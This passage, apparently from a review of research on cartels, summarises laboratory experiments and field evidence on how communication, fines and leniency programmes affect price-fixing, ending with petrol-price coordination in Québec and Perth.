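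The evidence that students feared a reproach is indirect. Of the 76 students who could chat throughout, 56 never received one, and they cheated on 2% of agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49%. Some of that gap would exist even if reproach deterred nobody, because students who keep their agreements give others no reason to reproach them. The 20 cheated slightly more after a reproach (52%), so receiving one didn't make them more honest as a group. If reproach deters cheating, it must do so because students anticipate it, an explanation Cooper and Kühn describe as an "educated guess".

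Two other results fit the guess. Vague threats, which named no price, reduced cheating among recipients by about 25 percentage points when students could chat throughout, but had no effect when they could chat only beforehand. In a follow-up with a threat menu, students could also send a fixed message between the periods but had no way to insult anyone, and collusion did not change. Andersson and Wengström, whom Cooper and Kühn cite, found that renegotiation by fixed messages reduced cooperation in a similar game.

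Managers may care less than students about a stranger's anger. They answer to colleagues in their own firm, and Cooper and Kühn suggest that managers may see business like poker, where misleading an opponent isn't considered immoral.

### Meetings, refusals and plain speaking

Cartel members also learn something from a rival's willingness to talk. Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, studied this at the University of Potsdam in 151 markets, each with two students as sellers and a third as the competition authority. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 10, with a competitive price of 1 (or zero) and a joint-profit price of 10. After ten silent rounds, sellers said whether they wanted to chat. Any chat window stayed open for five minutes, and ten more rounds followed.

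In some markets the window opened only if both sellers wanted it, and in others it opened regardless. Some sellers saw each other's answer before the chat and some didn't. Average asking prices in the last ten rounds were:

| Rule for the chat | Both wanted to talk | At least one refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only if both agree, answers shown | 9.41 | 5.54 (no chat) |
| Opens regardless, answers shown | 8.84 | 5.24 |
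| Opens only if both agree, answers hidden | 7.84 | 5.80 (no chat) |
| Opens regardless, answers hidden | 7.47 | 7.28 |

In Andres and Bruttel's experiment, pairs of sellers that could not talk set prices at a little over half of the joint-profit price, much like Fonseca and Normann's silent pairs. A chat raised prices even if one seller hadn't wanted it, as long as the other didn't know about the refusal. If the other seller could see the refusal, prices were no higher than in markets without a chat window. Andres and Bruttel take this result as support for the weight European courts already give to a firm publicly distancing itself from a cartel meeting.

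The benefit of seeing that both sellers wanted to talk is less certain. Only six to nine markets under each rule had two willing sellers. Where the window opened only if both agreed, sellers could infer each other's answers without being shown them, yet they still priced lower than sellers who saw the answers on the screen.

A refusal could have this effect because cooperation depends on what a seller expects from its partner. In the model that Andres and Bruttel use, the partner either copies the seller's previous price or always undercuts. Undercutting earns 90 once, the competitive price earns 5 per round, and the cartel earns 48 after the expected fine. With ten rounds left, a seller should cooperate only if the probability λ that its partner is a copier satisfies

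λ ≥ 2(90 + 5)/((48 − 5)(10 − 3)) ≈ 0.63.

A refusal to talk could easily push a seller's estimate below that level.

Andres and Bruttel also used software to sort the chats by their words. Explicit chats contained many numbers and words such as "agreement" and "profit", while indirect ones contained smileys and vague words like "high". After controlling for whether both sellers had wanted to talk and whether the answers were visible, they found that an explicit chat raised the price by 1.71 more than an indirect one. An indirect chat raised it by only 0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the indirect chats came from markets where the fine depended on what sellers wrote and did, so those sellers had a reason to be vague.

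Sellers chose their own words here too, and those already set on colluding may have written more plainly. Clear words were also not enough when both sellers knew that at least one of them hadn't wanted to talk. In the five such markets where they discussed prices explicitly, the average price was 4.97.

*Communication and collusion in oligopoly experiments* (Andres and Bruttel, 2025) pooled chats from several studies and found that agreements on specific behaviour accounted for the effect of talk, while threats, promises and appeals to joint benefit had no effect. This may conflict less than it seems to with Cooper and Kühn's evidence that threats matter most. Almost every pair in Cooper and Kühn's chats had an agreement, so agreements could hardly explain why some pairs cheated and others didn't. Their game also made a mild response to cheating useless. In an ordinary repeated market, a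 seller who loses its customers will usually cut its own price in the next round, and its rivals probably expect this without a warning.

### Records of the past and plans for the future

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel depends on its members' ability to detect secret cheating. If sellers mostly need to catch cheats, good sales figures might work as well as talking. *Communication and Market Sharing*, by Freitag, Roux and Thöni, compares hard information (verifiable facts about past conduct) with soft information (non-binding statements about future conduct).

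Their main experiment had three sellers and three markets, each in the colour of one seller. For five periods, each seller had its own market to itself. Then all the markets opened to everyone for 15 more periods, and sellers chose how much to supply in each. Some groups saw exactly who had sold what, while others saw only their own sales and the total. Some groups also had a single three-minute chat after period 10. The competitive price was 20 and the joint-profit price was 38. Average prices after period 10 were:

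| Sales figures | No chat | One chat |
|---|---|---|
| Own sales and total only | 21.8 | 33.8 |
| Each rival's sales shown | 23.7 | 34.1 |

Silent sellers scored 0.10 on the strength scale without detailed sales figures and 0.21 with them, while sellers who chatted scored nearly 0.8 either way. The small gain from detailed figures wasn't statistically significant with three markets, but it came close to the usual 5% threshold when Freitag and colleagues added groups with a fourth market.

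Sellers in the silent groups almost never stayed out of each other's markets, although this was an obvious plan after five periods as monopolists in markets of their own colour. About half of the groups that could chat agreed to stay out. In one conversation, a seller proposed that everyone supply 12 units in every market, and another suggested 36 units each at home. Both plans gave the same profit. The sellers chose the home markets because it "is easier", and the whole discussion took 13 short messages.

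In about a third of the chats, the group failed to agree on a plan, and prices rose only slightly. Threats appeared in roughly a tenth of the groups with several markets, and the two people who classified the messages often disagreed about what counted as one. Freitag and colleagues conclude that the chat helped mainly because all three sellers said they agreed to a common plan.

One chat was enough to keep supply low until the last two periods. This is surprising because Lee and Hoffman's groups of three couldn't sustain high prices even when they could text before every second round. But the lowest bidder in their experiment won everything, so cheating did more damage. The plan probably mattered too. When three sellers shared a single market and had to limit their output, supply gradually rose back towards the competitive level after the chat. Sellers may need to talk less often if they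 only have to stay out of each other's territory.

### Four things talk supplied

Silent sellers would need another source for each of the following:

- A target, meaning a particular price or division of the market. A focal point or a price leader could provide one, although the silent groups with coloured home markets mostly ignored theirs.
- A punishment that both sides expect and that costs a cheater more than cheating gains. Sellers can discover it by experience, but only after somebody has cheated.
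- Reassurance that the others mean to follow the plan. A long record of high prices might give it, or the knowledge that a rival decides in the same way, as two copies of one AI model might.
- Repair after cheating, including the chance to complain without starting a price war. A silent seller can only raise its price again and hope that the others follow.

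## What sellers do when talk is punished and confession is rewarded

A competition authority can't prevent real sellers from communicating. It can only fine them for how they use that communication, and they may then stop talking, carry on as before or use vaguer language. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2023), in *How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*, ran an experiment to see which they choose.

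The experiment's 269 participants, in Potsdam and Berlin, made up 73 markets. Each market had three sellers of similar but not identical products, who chose whole-number prices from 0 to 12 for at least 25 rounds. At the competitive price of 3, each seller earned 100 points per round, and at the joint-profit price of 9 each earned 180. A seller who cut to 5 while the others stayed at 9 earned 322 and left them with 20 each. From the second round on, a chat window opened for a minute before every pricing decision, whether or not the sellers wanted it.

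In 23 of the markets, sellers could write freely without consequence. In the other 50, a fourth participant played the competition authority. Each round carried a 10% risk of an investigation, and any seller could also start one by reporting the group. The authority then read all the chats and prices, estimated how long a cartel had existed, and fined each seller nothing, half or all of its recent profit. A seller could lose at most 540 points, or three rounds of full cartel profit. The authority was paid more the closer its verdicts came to those of a specialist in competition law, who later rated every seller in every round. Innocent chat therefore carried no fine, whereas in most earlier experiments with fines, merely agreeing to communicate counted as the offence.

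| | No fines | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, rounds 2–25 | 8.84 | 6.64 |
| Strength (share of the possible overcharge) | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Extent of cartel conduct, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Share of chat about explicit price-fixing | 32% | 9% |
| Share of chat made up of hints | 4% | 10% |

The threat of fines cut cartel conduct by about two thirds but the overcharge by only 38%. One reason for the gap is that sellers whom the specialist cleared still charged 5.71 on average, a strength of 0.45. Another is that the specialist relied partly on the chats, so a group that reached a high price by hinting could get a milder rating than a group that named the price. Andres and colleagues therefore treat the price as the better measure of what plain talk achieves. Fines also lowered the average price in the remaining cartels to 7.82, compared with 8.96 where talk carried no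 risk.

### From numbers to hints

To measure how the wording changed, Andres and colleagues used an algorithm that sorted words into 25 topics based on which words tended to appear in the same chats. They counted a topic as explicit if "9", the joint-profit price, was among its ten most typical words, and two topics were. To identify hints, they looked for words that sellers used relatively more often under the threat of fines, and found "higher" and "price". Three topics contained one of these words. One was mostly excuses for raising prices, with words such as "quality" and "customer". The other two were vague appeals to go higher and talk of joint benefits. Two people who classified the messages by hand found the same shift. Explicit messages fell from 15% to 4% of the total, and hints rose from 1% to 9%.

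The hints did not raise prices. In the first round, before anyone could chat, the average price was 6.29 in the markets without fines and 6.03 in the markets with them. When the chat opened in round 2, the average price jumped to 8.46 in the markets without fines and stayed at 6.03 in the markets with them. But prices there did not later drift down to the competitive level, although they usually do among silent sellers. Andres and colleagues think the hints, or the rest of the chat, may have kept them from falling.

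Among the markets with fines, groups that hinted more charged less. In groups whose chats were relatively explicit, the average price was 7.46 with few hints and 6.66 with many. In the less explicit groups, the averages were 6.62 and 5.81. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance, and they don't show that hinting lowers prices, because sellers who can't reach an agreement may keep hinting for longer.

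Hints did offer some protection. Investigations led to a fine 83% of the time when sellers had communicated explicitly and 43% of the time when they had communicated indirectly. One group noticed in the instructions that the authority would read the whole chat, so it tried to bury the evidence by sending close to 60 messages in some rounds, many of them gibberish. Two groups planned to agree once and then say nothing more, but neither managed to keep quiet. Looking at individual markets, Andres and colleagues report that cartels that did fall silent seemed to receive smaller fines, while groups that kept talking seemed better at surviving an investigation.

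### How much of the effect ran through the words

Fines can lower prices by making sellers afraid to collude, or by making them talk too vaguely to reach an agreement. Andres and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a mediation analysis. This method estimates how much fines reduce explicit talk and how much prices change with explicit talk under the same rule on fines, then combines the two estimates. They attribute 0.39 of the total price fall of 2.20, or 17.5%, to less explicit talk and 1.82 to everything else (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding).

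That figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the part due to wording runs from a price fall of 0.91 to a rise of 0.05. Andres and colleagues see their estimate as a lower bound because the data had little variation. Without fines, nearly every group charged about 9 however much it discussed prices. With fines, prices varied a lot, but hardly any group was very explicit.

As in the other chat experiments, sellers chose their own words, so those who trusted each other may have both written more plainly and charged more. If so, the true share is smaller than a fifth. The estimate could also be too low, because explicitness is measured as a share of all talk. Three sellers who agree on a price of 9 in a few words and then chat about the weekend for 20 rounds have a complete agreement but score low on explicitness, so the estimate would miss some of the effect of what they said.

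For the same reasons, the remaining 1.82 does not measure how much fines would have lowered prices if everyone had kept writing as before. Measuring that would require an experiment that controls the wording as well as the fines. Cooper and Kühn's message menus controlled what sellers could say, but their sellers faced no authority. The 2.20 is much more reliable because it comes from a direct comparison of markets with and without fines.

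### A leniency rule that changed nothing

The 50 markets with fines were of two types. In 23, a seller who reported the group paid its fine like everyone else, and in 27 the first to report paid nothing. In theory, this leniency rule should have mattered a great deal. If cheating brings back the competitive price for good, then without fines a seller does better by keeping to 9 when

180/(1 − δ) ≥ 322 + 100δ/(1 − δ),

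which gives a critical discount factor of 0.64. A 10% risk of losing 540 points costs a cartel member 54 per round. Fines alone raise the threshold only to 0.68. With leniency, a cheat can escape that cost by reporting, while an honest member's profit per round drops from 180 to 126, and the threshold rises to 0.88. After round 25 the chance of another round was two in three, just enough to sustain a price of 9 without fines and far too little with leniency. More complicated schemes could still survive. Sellers could take turns at charging 12 while the other two charged 7, which needs at most 0.61 even with leniency.

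Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021), in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, compared the two types of market and found almost no difference.

| | Fines only | Fines with leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of cartel conduct | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Average price | 6.70 | 6.59 |
| Explicit messages | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Average length of a group's first cartel (rounds) | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Cartels that a member reported | 4 of 32 | 10 of 44 |

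With about 25 markets of each type, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. The differences in the last two rows are in the direction that supporters of leniency would expect, but neither is statistically significant. The design also left out evidence from cartel members who come forward after an investigation has begun, which authorities value in practice.

### Fewer cartels, but steadier ones

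Earlier experiments had made leniency look much more powerful. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2012) used pairs of sellers in Stockholm and Rome, with the same price scale and the same competitive and joint-profit prices. Both sellers had to press a button before they could communicate, and pressing it made them a cartel. For 30 seconds, each then entered the lowest price it would accept, and the lower of the two became the agreed price. They couldn't threaten, promise or explain anything.

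Each cartel had a 10% chance of detection per round, and the fine was 200 points. Members could report the cartel secretly before they saw their partner's price or openly afterwards. If only one member reported, it escaped the fine in one version, and in another it also received the fine its partner paid.

| Rule | Rounds with a cartel in place | Members undercutting the agreed price | Average price in cartels | Average price overall |
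|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 96% | 56% | 4.97 | 4.92 |
| Fines only | 58% | 42% | 6.14 | 5.35 |
| Fines with leniency | 26% | 37% | 7.02 | 4.85 |
| Fines with a reward | 23% | 78% | 5.34 | 3.97 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone, yet buyers paid about as much as they would have with no law. Fines without leniency raised the average price. Both policies reduced the number of cartels, but cartel members undercut each other less and charged more.

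Selection may be part of the explanation. Without a law, 27% of prices in the first round of a new cartel were 4 or lower, so some sellers were agreeing to a high price only to undercut it. That proportion fell to about 16% with fines and 17% with leniency. Bigoni and colleagues think selection is only a partial explanation, because prices were also higher among sellers who did not cheat so blatantly.

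The experimenters put more weight on how the law helped sellers punish each other. With fines alone, reporting cost the reporter a full fine too, but sellers whose partner had cheated still reported in 29% of cases. When the experimenters removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.03 to 3.55. In another version, sellers met a new partner every round, so they could not gain by deterring a partner from cheating again, yet they reported cheats even more often. Many people will apparently pay to punish a cheat, and that threat made agreements safer.

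Under leniency, about 70% of the sellers who undercut their partner secretly reported the cartel at the same time. This prevented the partner from punishing them with a report, but it also destroyed any trust between the two. Sellers who cheated after at least one round of successful collusion went on to earn 119 per round, compared with 160 under fines alone and a competitive profit of 100. Members of a working cartel under leniency therefore had a good reason not to cheat, and Bigoni and colleagues suggest that sellers learned this during a session.

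The average cartel price of 7.02 under leniency somewhat overstates how well those cartels kept prices up. A report ended the cartel at once, so the price war that followed counted as competition. With fines alone, sellers usually fought their price wars while still legally in a cartel, so those low prices counted toward the cartel average. The price in the first round after two sellers had communicated avoids this problem. It was 6.66 with leniency, 6.99 with fines alone and 5.93 with no law. There is therefore good evidence that cartels under leniency were steadier than cartels with no law, but not that they were steadier than cartels facing only fines.

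Rewards lowered the average price. Sellers still formed 120 cartels, but members reported 118 of them in the first round. In most cases, a seller seems to have joined the cartel in order to report the partner and collect the partner's fine.

### Fear of the partner

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a follow-up experiment with 256 students in Rome on why leniency deterred so many sellers. Some sessions had a fine of 1,000 points and no chance of detection, so sellers risked a fine only if one of them confessed. With leniency, attempts to communicate were nearly 50 percentage points less common than with no law. The instructions may explain part of that drop, since they described communication as illegal only in sessions with fines. But attempts were also 26 points less common than in sessions with the same fine and zero chance of detection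 but no leniency.

Bigoni and colleagues explain this by how much trust an agreement requires. Let β be the lowest probability of an honest partner at which a seller should keep to the agreement. Write V with two letters, the first for the seller's own conduct and the second for its partner's, where h means honest and c means cheating. Then

β = (Vcc − Vhc) / [(Vcc − Vhc) + (Vhh − Vch)].

Vcc − Vhc is what a seller loses by being honest with a cheat. Suppose that any cheating ends cooperation for good and that a cheat charges 7 when the agreed price is 9. With the profits in this experiment, β is then about 0.31 without leniency. With leniency, a cheat also reports, so an honest partner loses 1,000 points, while two cheats both report and lose 500 each. That raises β to about 0.66. A seller who thinks its partner has an even chance of being honest would therefore collude without leniency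 but not with it, even though the authority detects nothing by itself in either case.

Raising the chance of detection from zero to 2% reduced attempts to communicate by 16 points when there were only fines, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points with leniency. This supports the view that sellers under leniency were already more worried about their partners than about the authority.

Deterrence again did not guarantee low prices. With leniency, a fine of 1,000 and no chance of detection, the overall average price was 4.70, compared with 4.27 with no law. Few pairs communicated, but those that did charged 7.93 on average.

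### What changes when sellers can really talk

In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2021) had pairs of students in Groningen play sellers who could chat freely. Each seller chose a price from 1 to 10, and the cheaper one served the whole market. As in the button-pressing experiments, both had to agree before the chat opened, and opening it made them a cartel until the authority caught them. If nobody reported, the authority had a 15% chance of catching them each round. Members could also report after hearing that an investigation had begun, as many real firms do.

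| | No authority | Fines only | Fines with leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an undetected cartel | 86% | 39% | 25% |
| Average round in which the first cartel formed | 3.8 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Average price, rounds 1–5 | 6.72 | 7.80 | 5.66 |
| Average price, rounds 16–20 | 8.42 | 8.32 | 8.21 |

Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that leniency delays cartels but does not deter them. By the end, prices were nearly the same under all three rules, partly because many pairs kept charging the agreed price after the authority caught them.

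Under leniency, 73% of the pairs that talked agreed in their chats not to report if an investigation began, and more than a third made agreements about later communication, such as never chatting again. One pair did both in its first conversation and made leniency part of the punishment: "if one violate the rule, the other will report as a penalty". Members broke only about 8% of their price agreements. Dijkstra and colleagues put the rate at between 37% and 97% in the experiments with restricted messages.

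Still, "does not deter" is a little strong. A drop from 39% to 25% is a reduction of more than a third, and with 17 or 18 pairs under each version of the rules, a real effect could fail to reach statistical significance. Buyers also gain from a delay of four rounds out of twenty, even if prices catch up later.

### Why the experiments disagree

Andres and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their leniency results and the earlier ones. The first is that pressing the button takes less commitment than negotiating a price, so it probably creates many weak cartels that a leniency rule can easily break. The button also gives each seller a veto, so a small change in willingness to communicate has a larger effect on how many cartels form. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, leniency reduced attempts to communicate by a third compared with fines alone (from 57% to 38%) and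 the formation of new cartels by 43%. The second explanation is that leniency works by making members suspicious of each other, which may be harder when they have chatted for a while, even about nothing in particular.

The button can't fully explain the disagreement, since Dijkstra and colleagues used one too and still found little effect. Free chat may not fully explain it either. Later writers often group the 2007 leniency experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten with the restricted ones, but its sellers could chat freely for ten minutes before setting a price only once. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, leniency lowered prices in that experiment without reducing the number of cartels, while Bigoni and colleagues read the same results as significant deterrence. If leniency did work in that setting, chat may weaken it only when sellers also have future dealings with each other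 to protect. Neither of the teams that found little effect with free chat also ran markets with restricted messages, so their experiments don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the chat and how much from other differences in design.

A recent experiment in Besançon suggests that sellers who can chat freely still worry about being reported. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, studied what happens when a cartel's customers can sue for damages after the authority has caught it. Leniency removes the fine but usually not these claims. The truck maker MAN, for instance, reported a European cartel and escaped all fines, but still faces damages claims in Spain. The experiment put 118 participants in pairs and closely followed the Groningen design.

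| Rule on damages | Rounds with a cartel (first ten rounds) | Members reporting, when in a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| No damages | 27% | 30% |
| Each seller pays half | 48% | 11% |
| A lone reporter's share passes to its partner | 59% | 13% |
| A public fund pays the reporter's share | 35% | 18% |

More pairs formed cartels when damages were added, and members reported them less often, although in theory damages should make cartels less common by raising the cost of getting caught. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that sellers trusted each other more because reporting had become less attractive. If that is right, fear of being reported stopped some pairs from forming cartels in the markets without damages, even though they could chat freely.

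Every market in the Besançon experiment had leniency, so the results do not show what would happen without it. The evidence is also thin, with only 12 to 20 pairs under each rule. A 2023 experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, which Brisset and Peterlé discuss, found that damages made cartels less common when sellers could exchange only intended prices, but had a much weaker effect when sellers could chat freely.

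The experiments support fines more firmly than leniency. Where sellers could talk freely, adding fines to a market with no cartel law more than halved the extent of cartels in both Groningen and the German laboratories, though it lowered average prices only in the German ones. Leniency had a large additional effect on cartels only in some games where sellers could barely talk. The students who played the sellers also had no career or freedom to lose, whereas in countries where executives can go to prison, the first to confess gains far more than the money at stake in a few rounds of a game.

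### Guarded talk is not silence

In the German markets with fines, sellers still had a minute of chat before every decision, and some used it to name prices. The strength of 0.61 therefore describes three sellers who could still talk but had to be careful. In Lee and Hoffman's auctions and Harrington and colleagues' markets, three silent sellers ended up close to the competitive price. That comparison suggests that even guarded talk helps sellers a lot, but the games were different. In the German one, undercutting did not take every customer, and prices were already halfway to the joint-profit level before any chat. Andres and colleagues ran no markets without a chat window, so nobody knows how far those prices would have fallen without chat.

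Pairs that could have communicated but didn't are a closer approximation to silent sellers. In the follow-up in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues found that these pairs charged an average price of 3.53, a strength of 0.09. In Groningen, where the competitive price was 1 and the joint-profit price was 10, pairs that had not yet formed a cartel charged 3.96 with fines and 3.40 with leniency, a strength of about 0.3. Fonseca and Normann's silent pairs reached 0.5.

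The lower figures may overstate how poorly sellers coordinate without talking. In these pairs at least one seller had usually turned down the chance to talk, and people who refuse to talk may also be less interested in high prices. The sellers also knew they could open the channel in a later round, which gave them less reason to work out how to coordinate silently.

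## Markets after a cartel ends, and markets that never had one

Unlike sellers who have never talked, sellers who stop talking after running a cartel know which price to charge and whether their rivals kept their word. To see how much this helps, Fonseca and Normann ran six four-seller markets in reverse order, with the chat window open for the first 29 rounds and closed for the last 24. The average selling price after the chat closed was 67.0, compared with 6.0 in four-seller markets where the sellers had not yet talked.

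This persistence of high prices after sellers can no longer talk is called carry-over here (economists call it hysteresis). The four-seller markets that never had a chat window stayed close to the competitive price to the end, so practice doesn't explain it. The former four-seller cartels even did better than silent pairs, who averaged about 50. But the six markets differed widely, and the gap between 67.0 and 6.0 is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Prices also drifted down after the chat window closed, so a longer game might have shown a smaller effect.

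### What sellers learn about each other

Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, ran an experiment with 228 students at the University of East Anglia to find the cause of carry-over. Each seller in a group of three had a cost of 90 and chose a price from 90 to 102, and the cheapest made the sale. In the first ten rounds, sellers could click a button to show that they wanted to agree on 102. If all three clicked, they had a non-binding agreement. The button then disappeared without warning, and the game went on for at least ten more rounds.

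The table shows how far the average selling price was above cost, out of a possible 12.

| Condition | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No button at any point | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Button | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Button, after ten extra rounds without it | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Button, with a risk of fines | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Button, with fines and leniency | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Button, then new partners from round 11 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

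Groups that had the button and stayed together kept most of their margin after the button was removed. Fines and leniency lowered prices in both phases, mostly because fewer groups managed to collude in the first place.

At first, carry-over was stronger after a more successful cartel. Each early round in which all three sellers had agreed on 102 and charged it was associated with a selling price 0.13 higher in rounds 11 to 15, or 1.3 higher for a group that had done so ten times. From round 16, the relationship turned slightly negative. Chowdhury and Crede suggest, without being sure, that sellers who had colluded well may have punished each other more harshly once somebody cheated. Some of the early link may come from the students themselves, because a cooperative group would tend to collude well with or without the button.

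The last row of the table gives better evidence, because the experimenters decided who got new rivals. These students had also used the button, but from round 11 they faced strangers. Their selling price fell at once, almost to the level of groups that had never had a button. They seem to have learned what to expect from two particular rivals. If they had learned only that high prices are profitable, they could have applied that lesson with strangers too.

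These students knew from the start that they would change partners at some point. They cheated on 70% of their agreements, compared with 36% in the ordinary button condition, so they had weaker cartels to carry over. But that weakness can't easily explain why prices dropped exactly when the partners changed.

Chowdhury and Crede compare the change of partners to barring convicted managers from their industry. The comparison is loose because the experiment replaced every seller in the market at once, whereas a firm that loses its pricing manager keeps its records and reputation.

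Carry-over also distorts the damages cartels pay. Courts often estimate an overcharge by comparing the cartel's price with the price after it ended. For the 19 successful cartels whose members stayed together, Chowdhury and Crede estimated average damage of 53.8 points using pre-cartel prices as the benchmark, and 17.4 using post-cartel prices. Real firms have an extra reason to keep prices up during a lawsuit, because a smaller drop makes the cartel look less harmful.

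### What Québec's petrol stations lost with the telephone

In 2004, Canada's Competition Bureau began investigating petrol stations in four Québec towns. It tapped telephones in 2005 and early 2006 and made the investigation public in May 2006 by executing search warrants. Clark and Houde (2014), in *The Effect of Explicit Communication on Pricing*, used the recorded calls and weekly prices to study what happened when the sellers could no longer safely talk.

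While the cartel was running in Victoriaville, which had 25 stations, a typical price increase took 65 calls between sellers. Some of the more efficient stations had less to gain from the cartel, so the others let them raise their prices later and pick up customers in the meantime. They used the calls to agree on when each station would move. Price cuts took about 25 calls. The cartel's leader told stations to wait for his signal, match the lowest price in town and never go below it. The documents contain only two cases of a station disobeying, and in both the leader threatened or bargained instead of starting a price war.

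In April 2005, two company representatives discussed a plan by one of their firms to stop its staff from talking to competitors about prices. They agreed that without such talk "it is impossible to manage gasoline prices" and that they would have to pay people to drive around reading price signs.

The next table gives typical margins in Canadian cents per litre over the province's price floor, which roughly tracks the wholesale cost.

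| Stations | 2002 to May 2006 | After the warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Victoriaville | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Thetford Mines | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Magog | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Sherbrooke | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Other towns with a similar price pattern | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Competitive towns | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Margins in the four cartel towns fell 2.3 cents more than in the competitive towns, closing nearly three quarters of the gap between them. When stations cut prices, they made larger cuts. They appear to have tried at least twice to restore the old margins, without success.

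Sherbrooke and Magog kept most of their advantage over the competitive towns, but Victoriaville kept none. These figures come from only six stations, and the data end 41 weeks after the warrants.

Besides stopping the calls, the warrants frightened people, and a frightened seller may lower its price to look innocent. In that case, the fall in prices overstates the value of the calls. But the cartels had already become unstable during 2005, and any carry-over of collusion would have kept later prices above the competitive level, both of which would make the fall understate that value. Clark and Houde treat the fall of about one cent in their comparison with the similar towns as a lower bound. Clark had been an expert in a class action against the firms. By September 2012, seven companies and 27 individuals had pleaded guilty, while others were still fighting the charges.

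High prices could still have returned after 41 weeks of failed attempts. *Cartel Instability and Price Wars* (Clark, Duarte and Houde, 2024) describes an earlier collapse in Québec City, where just over 300 stations had earned about 5.6 cents a litre in the late 1990s. In January 2000, one independent station in the last year of its contract cut its price. Its supplier had guaranteed it a minimum margin, so it could sell more petrol while the supplier bore much of the loss. Margins across the city fell almost to zero and stayed there for nearly a year. No station wanted to raise its price first, because a station charging two cents more than its neighbours could lose 36% of its sales.

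Independent retailers complained to the province's energy regulator that December. After an investigation and government intervention, margins rose above their pre-war level and prices became more uniform. Clark and colleagues leave open whether the coordination before and after the war was tacit or explicit. The later pattern resembled that of the four cartel towns, so the recovery in Québec City may have involved communication.

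### Perth's Thursday price rise

Petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, are the best-documented case of sellers who seem to have coordinated through prices alone. Since 2001, a state programme called FuelWatch has required every station to submit its next day's prices by 2 pm and hold them for 24 hours. FuelWatch publishes the prices the same afternoon. Byrne and de Roos collected 1.6 million of them, from 2001 to the start of 2015, for *Learning to Coordinate* (2019).

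Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles. They jumped by about 11 cents a litre, then fell by a cent or two a day until the next jump. The jump was risky because a chain that raised its price alone was stuck with the high price for at least a day. Until 2009, jumps came on any day of the week, sometimes a month apart.

BP, which had the most stations (22%), led the change. In April 2009, after an oil price shock had disrupted the cycle, it began raising its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved to Fridays and the others followed. BP stuck to Wednesdays for four months, although this made its petrol 10–15% more expensive than its rivals' for two days a week. In December it gave up and moved to Fridays too. With no leader, the cycle was unstable until February 2010.

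Then, for one week in March, BP skipped its Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles raised prices on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with only some of its stations. Over the next two years it led with fewer and fewer stations. In six separate weeks it didn't lead at all, apparently to test whether the others still needed it. The first time, Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday. The next two times, they raised prices on Thursday without any lead. BP stopped leading for good in August 2012, more than three years after it had started.

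The chains also settled on cutting prices by exactly two cents a day between jumps, or 12 cents over six days, so Thursday's price determined prices for the whole week. BP used its Wednesday stations to push that price up, and their typical margin rose from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 in July 2012. Thursday margins kept rising after BP stopped leading, from about 16 cents to 19 by January 2015. A station priced two cents above the others on Thursday usually cut by four cents on Friday, so it was out of line for only one day.

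Fonseca and Normann's groups of four sellers who could not communicate never achieved comparable coordination. One likely reason is that BP could raise prices first at a dozen stations and keep the rest of its network competitive, whereas a laboratory seller has only one price and risks all its sales by raising it. BP also had about 1,200 days to teach its rivals the pattern, while the students had 29 rounds.

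It is less clear how much this cost drivers. The average margin in Perth rose from 4.85 Australian cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 afterwards, but margins rose in other Australian cities too. Byrne and de Roos estimate that the part specific to Perth was between 1.00 and 3.49 cents, an increase of 19% to 64%, depending on which years and weeks they include. In the Québec towns, margins fell by 2.3 cents relative to competitive towns when the calls stopped. The currencies, years and methods differ, but the effect of coordination through prices in Perth does not look trivial next to that of the Québec cartel, which needed 65 calls for one increase. Nobody has estimated the joint-profit price in Perth, so the strength of coordination there on the zero-to-one scale is unknown.

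Byrne and de Roos can't rule out that the firms talked to each other. But the process was clumsy, which is some evidence that they didn't, at least early on. Firms that were talking could have quickly settled the choice between Thursday and Friday, whereas BP spent four months overcharging two days a week.

### How long it lasted

Stations were still making the Thursday jumps and two-cent cuts when Byrne and de Roos's data ended. According to FuelWatch's *Perth weekly petrol price cycle disrupted* (2020), stations raised prices on Thursdays until June 2015 and then on Tuesdays until early 2020, when the big brands began to choose different days. The Tuesday increase had averaged about 20 cents, but it fell to 14 cents on 28 January and 10 cents a week later. Perth's sellers had by then raised prices on the same day each week for nearly ten years, changing the day once. The notice doesn't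 include margins, so the extra profit may have ended before the disruption or continued after it.

Coordination in Melbourne took longer to settle. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a talk by Byrne about six retailers who could see each other's prices almost in real time through a private service. Woolworths wanted to raise its prices some hours after the leaders did, so that it could win customers in the meantime. The leaders tolerated a short delay but let prices collapse when it grew too long, once selling below wholesale cost for four weeks. One stretch of the dispute lasted 18 months.

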